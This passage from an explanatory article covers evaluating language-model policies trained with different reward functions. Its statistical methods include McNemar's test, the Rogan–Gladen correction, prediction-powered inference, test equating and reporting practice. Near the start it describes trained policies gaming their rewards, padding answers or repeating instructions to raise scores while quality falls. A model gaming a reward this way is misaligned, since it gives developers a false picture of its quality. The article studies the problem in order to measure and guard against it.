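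The last method, CALIF, gives the bonus only if an answer's likelihood falls between two limits. The researchers set these limits by having the starting model answer each request with and without the added instruction. An answer more likely than the upper limit gets no reward, so the policy no longer benefits from repetition. The policy trained with CALIF improved much less on the instruction checks than the policy trained on those checks alone, but its answers were better. It was the only trained policy in the table that followed noticeably more instructions without losing quality.

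### Checking one score with another

A developer who doubts a rising reward usually checks another score, such as a benchmark result or a second judge's ratings. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics have the same problems, so the second score may be wrong in the same way as the first.

The main shared problem is spurious correlation. Good answers in the training data may tend to be long, confident and well formatted, so a model that learns to score answers may give credit for these features even when the content is poor. If the reward and the metric both favour long answers, a policy that pads its answers will raise both. This probably happened when Li and colleagues trained a policy on GRM-llama-3B. After training, GPT-4 rated the policy's answers higher, but people rated them lower.

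Agreement between two model judges doesn't show that their scores are accurate. Gehrmann asked several language models whether the statements in a summary came from the article it summarised. The two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other in 89% of cases, compared with 73% for human raters. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text. Yet both were less accurate than a dedicated metric trained on human judgments of such summaries.

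A dedicated metric can sometimes be a useful check on a model judge. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on pairs of translations that are hard to tell apart. For translations from English into Chinese, it chose the one people preferred in 86% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, the figures were only 59% for CometKiwi and 77% for GPT-4o, so a developer would have to test the metric first on the kind of text they want to score.

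Even a good metric can become a bad one when developers train on it. Before language-model judges existed, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems on metrics that count the words an output shares with a reference. Scores went up as the systems learned to produce words that matched the reference, but the sentences weren't fluent. Gehrmann connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He therefore warns against using a reward model as an evaluation metric, or the reverse.

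A comparison by Yoon and colleagues shows the difficulty. They trained two models with the instruction checks plus a bonus from a judge, and compared the results with CALIF. The judge and the later quality measurement used the same prompt but different models. For Tülu 3 8B, a policy trained with the stronger of two judges was rated higher for quality than the CALIF policy, 5.43 against 5.23. But it scored lower on all nine measures from the rubric benchmarks, whose criteria hadn't been part of its reward.

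For the other model, Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the judge's bonus again led to a higher quality rating, 5.32 against 4.95. But the judge-trained policy did better on only three of the nine rubric measures and worse on six, some of them by very little.

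## How can models trained on different rewards be compared?

The best way to compare two models trained on different rewards is to give them the same new questions and score all the answers with one measure that wasn't used to train either model. If no suitable measure exists, a developer can score both models with both rewards, or have people label a sample of the answers and use the labels to correct each score for the reward function's errors. Someone who has only the two scores can check how each reward scores very good and very bad answers, but this doesn't put the scores on a common scale.

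### One measure for both policies

Both policies should be tested on held-out questions, which neither saw in training. The developer needs to give them the same instructions and length limit, and extract their final answers in the same way. The measure should reflect what users need. It might be the share of programs that pass a set of tests for a coding assistant, or doctors' verdicts for medical advice.

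Amatya and colleagues needed a common measure because the five factuality methods came with different kinds of metrics. Three resembled precision, one gave credit for declining to answer, and one left declined questions out of the calculation. The researchers therefore used the same judge and claim checker for all five.

A common measure can still favour one of the models. Suppose one developer trained a policy on exact match with boxed answers and another used a judge. An exact-match test on new questions would favour the first policy, because it was trained to use the required format. A measure can also share a weakness with one of the rewards. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore for longer texts. Much like the FactGRPO reward, it counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant. When the researchers removed the irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method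 that produced long answers.

Small test sets can also produce the wrong ranking. Verma reports that the ranking changed when he expanded an evaluation from 36 samples to 500. If a policy answers half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4 with 500.

Developers can learn more from the same questions by comparing the policies question by question. The table gives invented results for 500 questions.

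| | Policy B correct | Policy B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A correct | 380 | 40 |
| Policy A wrong | 20 | 60 |

Policy A scores 84% and policy B scores 80% on the same 500 questions. Both were right or both were wrong on 440 of them, so those questions don't help to rank the policies. On the other 60, where only one was right, it was policy A 40 times. Equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test, and Amatya and colleagues used it for their short questions. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 500 questions, equally good policies would differ by at least 4 percentage points about 10% of the time.

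When a task has no correct answer to check, developers can ask people which policy's answer they prefer, or use a judge that neither developer used in training. They should show the two answers in random order, so that a preference for one position favours neither policy.

A win rate ignores how much better the preferred answer is. Yu gives an example in which one action always earns a reward of 0, while another earns 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the rest. The second action wins 90% of the comparisons, although it earns −1.1 on average. A high win rate could likewise hide rare but serious errors in a policy's answers.

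### Scoring both policies with both rewards

If the two rewards are the only measures, the developer can score both policies' answers with each reward. Suppose developers trained policy A on exact match and policy B on a judge's scores, starting from the same model. The starting model and both policies then answer the same 1,000 held-out questions, with these invented results.

| Answers from | Exact match | Judge |
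|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Policy A (trained on exact match) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Policy B (trained on the judge) | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The developers would probably have published 0.90 for policy A and 0.80 for policy B, but those scores come from different columns, and only scores in the same column are comparable. Policy A leads by 0.12 on exact match, and policy B leads by 0.10 on the judge's scores. Each policy leads on the reward it was trained on, and the sizes of the leads can't be compared because the two rewards are in different units, so the table doesn't show which policy is better.

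Both policies in the table beat the untrained model on both rewards, so some of what each policy learned also raised its score on the other reward. If the judge had given policy A less than 0.55, its training might have damaged something the judge measures, such as the explanations.

The developers can investigate why the rewards disagree by checking the answers that exact match rejected, 220 from policy B and 100 from policy A. Suppose the answers it accepted are all correct, and people check a random 50 of policy B's rejected answers. If 40 of the 50 are correct, then about 176 of the 220 are, and policy B answered about 96% of the questions correctly. Exact match was then mostly penalising policy B's wording. If only 5 of the 50 are correct, policy B answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and the judge may have been rewarding convincing mistakes. Policy A's rejected answers need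 the same check, since some of those may also be correct.

If one policy scores higher than the other under both rewards, that is stronger evidence that it is better, because it wins even on the reward the other was trained to maximise. The evidence is weaker if the two rewards share a flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly.

### Correcting scores with a labelled sample

Human labels can turn both scores into estimates of the same quantity, the share of correct answers. People label a random sample of each policy's answers as correct or wrong. The developer then counts how often the reward function accepts the correct ones (its recall) and the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). For a reward function that gives only 0 or 1, the formula for q from the comparison of 0.8 and 0.9 becomes

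$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - \text{false acceptance rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false acceptance rate}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table applies it to invented error rates.

| Reward function | Score | Recall | False acceptance rate | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.947 |
| Lenient judge | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.769 |
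| Strict judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.975 |

For the lenient judge, the calculation is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.769. The policy that scored 0.80 is much worse than the one that scored 0.90 on exact match if its score came from this judge, but better if it came from the strict judge.

#### How precise the corrected score is

The labelled sample is small, so the measured error rates are uncertain, and the corrected score inherits that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance:

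$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) \approx \frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{(1-q)^2 f(1-f)}{m_w} + \frac{q^2\, r(1-r)}{m_c}\right],$$

where a is the acceptance rate among n answers, r is the recall, f is the false acceptance rate, and the labelled sample contains m_c correct and m_w wrong answers. The first term in the brackets falls as the judge scores more answers, which costs little. The other two fall only as people label more answers.

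Suppose each policy has 1,000 scored answers, plus another 200 that are both scored and labelled by people. The 95% margin of error is about 0.04 for the exact-match policy and 0.07 for either judge's policy. With these margins, the developer can conclude that the exact-match policy, at 0.947, is better than the lenient judge's policy, at 0.769, but can't rank it against the strict judge's policy, at 0.975. They would need many more labels to establish that reversal.

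The Rogan–Gladen correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge and counting the correct answers in the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For all seven, human labels alone would have given a more precise result than the correction, though the strongest judges came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone.

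Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels differently. It measures how far the judge's average differs from the human average on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest:

$$\hat q_{\text{PPI}} = \bar J_{\text{all}} - \big(\bar J_{\text{lab}} - \bar H_{\text{lab}}\big).$$

Here J̄_all is the judge's mean score on the unlabelled answers, J̄_lab is its mean on the labelled ones, and H̄_lab is the share of the labelled ones that people marked correct. If the judge accepts 80% of the unlabelled answers and 82% of the labelled ones, and people accept 78% of the labelled ones, the estimate is 0.80 − (0.82 − 0.78) = 0.76. The method also works when the judge gives grades, because it uses only the average difference between the judge's scores and people's.

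A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat q_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar H_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\big(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_{\text{lab}}\big).$$

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it equals the PPI estimate. The developer chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The paper's formulas give the following margins for the lenient judge, again with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled answers.

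| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.058 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.073 |
| PPI | ±0.052 |
| PPI++ | ±0.046 |

PPI++ with 200 human labels is about as precise here as 330 human labels without a judge. The benefit depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the human labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The lenient judge's squared correlation is 0.47. Arawjo's software also does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels, because the methods are unreliable with so few.

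Arawjo's simulations show that judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees well with people, although developers often skip the correction in that case. Significance tests on raw judge scores could falsely show differences between equally good systems, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. In one demonstration with a real judge, agreement with people was "substantial", but the raw scores still produced a highly significant false finding.

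#### Why each policy needs its own labels

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every policy saves labelling, but the rates can differ between policies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, with 95% intervals in brackets.

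| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

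Gemma was slightly better than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw scores put it well behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates more than doubled this error. The judge's recall exceeded its false acceptance rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it accepted Gemma's correct answers only slightly more often than the wrong ones. The correction divides by this gap, which magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates.

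Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right direction but overestimated Gemma's lead threefold. With a judge this poor, it is best to make a weaker claim or use a different judge.

Using the same judge error rates to correct two models' scores can mislead when the models are closely matched. In the mathematics results, this shared correction gave Qwen a statistically significant lead when the two models were practically equal. Sharing the rates had seemed reasonable because the judge's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the models.

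Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labels are old. Suppose people labelled answers from an earlier policy that got half the questions right, and the lenient judge accepted 62.5% of those answers. PPI would then subtract 0.125 from the judge's scores. If a new policy gets 76.9% right, the judge's score is 0.80 and PPI would lower it to 0.675. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct value, 0.769, if the judge's error rates hadn't changed. The biology results show that these rates can change a great deal, so collecting fresh labels is safer than using either method with old ones.

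A developer who labels only the answers that look suspicious will overestimate the judge's error rates. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on PPI assumes that earlier results don't influence which answers people label next. The paper develops a version of PPI for rankings that allows this influence, so a developer can, for example, collect more votes on the models that are hardest to separate.

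### Anchoring a score

Sometimes only two published scores are available, each on different questions, with no answers to rescore or label. It then helps to know what scores other answers received under the same reward. The table shows invented results for two developers.

| Answers | Developer 1: exact match | Developer 2: judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor answers | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Untrained model | 0.70 | 0.65 |
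| Trained policy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reference answers | 1.00 | 0.90 |

These anchors make the judge's score easier to interpret. The reference answers average only 0.90, so a score of 0.80 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Anchors can also expose faults. If exact match gives the reference answers less than 1, the program that extracts or compares answers has a bug. If a judge gives fluent nonsense nearly the same score as a reference answer, its score carries little information about correctness.

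Rescaling each score so that deliberately poor answers get 0 and reference answers get 1 can overstate how often a policy is correct, because its wrong answers are usually more convincing than deliberately poor ones. Here, the judge's score becomes (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.86, compared with 0.90 for exact match. The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same form but uses the average scores of the policy's own correct and wrong answers. If those averages are 0.90 and 0.60, the share of correct answers is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or 67%.

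Comparing gains over the untrained model doesn't solve the problem. The first developer's policy gained 0.20 and the second's gained 0.15. If the second developer's scores again average 0.90 for correct answers and 0.60 for wrong ones, its policy's share of correct answers rose from 17% to 67%. That is 50 more correct answers per 100, compared with about 20 more for the first policy.

Gains, like average ratings, also assume that every step on a scale is the same size. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 distinction between ordinal scales, which give only an order, and interval scales, whose steps are equal. Stevens's rules allow averages and differences on interval scales, but only statistics such as the median on ordinal scales. A judge's ratings may be only ordinal. Test designers have often treated ordinal scores as interval scores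 anyway because the results were useful. That is a reasonable defence of averaging scores from one reward, but it doesn't show how to convert scores from one reward to another.

Matching scores by percentile gives results that depend on which policies are in the group. With this method, a developer ranks many policies on each reward and treats the 80th percentile on one as equal to the 80th percentile on the other. Suppose the median policy in a group trained for mathematics scores 0.80 from the judge and 0.90 on exact match, while the median policy in a group trained for conversation scores 0.80 from the same judge and 0.60 on exact match. A judge score of 0.80 would then convert to an exact-match score of 0.90 in the first group and 0.60 in the second.

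### When two tests can share a scale

Moses distinguishes equating, which keeps scores comparable across alternate forms of one test, from linking, which relates the scores of different tests. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* discusses a list of five requirements for equating by Neil Dorans and Paul Holland, two specialists in educational testing. Exact match and a typical judge fail most of them:

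1. Both tests must measure the same thing. Exact match measures agreement with a reference, while a judge may also measure clarity or completeness.
2. Both must be equally reliable. Exact match gives the same answer the same score every time, but a judge may not.
3. The conversion must work in both directions. If 0.80 on the judge becomes 0.90 on exact match, 0.90 on exact match must become 0.80 on the judge. A formula that predicts one score from the other usually fails this test, because predictions tend to move towards the average each time.
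4. It must not matter to the test-taker which test they take.
5. The conversion must be the same for every population of test-takers.

The article considers equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement. The fourth condition, equity, is the easiest to apply to policies. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) explains that the same reported score should support the same conclusions about two students, even if they answered almost entirely different questions. The choice of reward function matters for policies because one that writes terse, correct answers would do better on exact match, while one that explains itself well would do better with a judge.

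Percentiles failed the fifth condition in the example. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that when two tests can't be equated, the function that links their scores may differ between groups of people. They developed measures of how large these differences are. A developer could likewise fit the conversion separately for several families of models. If the results differ, no single conversion works for all of them.

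Equating is more realistic for two versions of the same reward function. If a provider withdraws a judge, the developer can score a large set of stored answers with both the old and new judges, using the same prompt, and work out how the scores correspond. Moses calls this a single-group design, because the same test-takers take both tests. Another design uses an anchor test, a set of shared questions that connects two groups who took different tests. This could help when the same reward function scored two policies on different but overlapping sets of questions. The shared questions would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the policies and how much from the questions.

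### Amazon's score bands

AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, gives general labels for scores from any custom reward function.

| Score | Label | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | Excellent | Deploy the model |
| 0.6–0.8 | Good | Consider minor improvements |
| 0.4–0.6 | Fair | Improve the model significantly |
| 0.0–0.4 | Poor | Review the training data and reward function |

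The customer writes the reward function, and the service passes on its output unchanged. According to the guide, the range depends on the customer's implementation, so the bands can't have a fixed meaning. The Hugging Face verifier had a recall of 0.47 on Huang and colleagues' science questions, so a policy that answered all of them correctly would be only "Fair". If a judge gives rejected answers an average of 7 out of 10, a policy that produced only such answers would be "Good".

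A total score may reveal little. In the guide's sample output, one answer gets 0.85 for accuracy, 0.90 for fluency and 0.75 overall. The overall score is lower than both of the others, so it can't be their average, and the sample doesn't show how the function combined them.

AWS warns that the bands are only general guidelines and tells customers to set their own thresholds based on business requirements, the baseline model's performance, the constraints of their field and the cost of further training. This is much better advice than the bands. A customer could, for example, label a few hundred answers, find the score above which at least 95% of them are good enough to use, and require new answers to reach it. They would have to repeat this after changing the reward function or retraining the policy.

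### What to report

Readers can't make any of these comparisons unless developers publish more than a score. The table gives an invented example of a fuller report for a policy that the lenient judge scored at 0.80.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward function and version | Share of answers that a yes/no judge accepts, scoring code version 3 |
| Judge and prompt | Exact model version, temperature 0, full prompt published, judge sees the reference answer |
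| Question set | 1,000 held-out questions about company policy |
| Spread of scores | 800 accepted and 200 rejected, including 12 for which the judge gave no valid verdict |
| Baseline | Untrained model scored 0.65 on the same questions |
| Error rates | Recall 0.95 and false acceptance rate 0.30, from 200 labelled answers by this policy |
| Corrected result | 77% correct, with a margin of error of 5 points (PPI++) |

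AWS also advises customers to track reward function versions alongside model versions. For a judge that gives grades, the spread should include how many answers received each grade.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that reports comparing two models state whether the models share one set of error rates and how much the judge's accuracy differs between them. It also recommends stating which sources of chance the intervals cover, such as the choice of questions, the labelled sample or repeated runs of the judge. An interval that covers only the choice of questions can be narrow and still miss the true value because of the judge's bias.

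Few reports currently contain this much. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers that introduced benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would have developers report confidence intervals and make some correction for judges' errors. Arawjo notes that such guidelines often don't specify which methods to use.
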